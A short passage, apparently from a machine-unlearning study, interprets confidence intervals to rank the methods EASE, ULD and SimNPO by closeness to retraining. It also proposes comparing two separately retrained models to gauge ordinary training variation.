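EASE and ULD are both closer to retraining than SimNPO, since their intervals do not overlap with SimNPO's. The EASE and ULD intervals overlap with each other, so their ranking is uncertain. Measuring the divergence between two separately retrained models would show how much of the remaining 0.016 is ordinary training variation.
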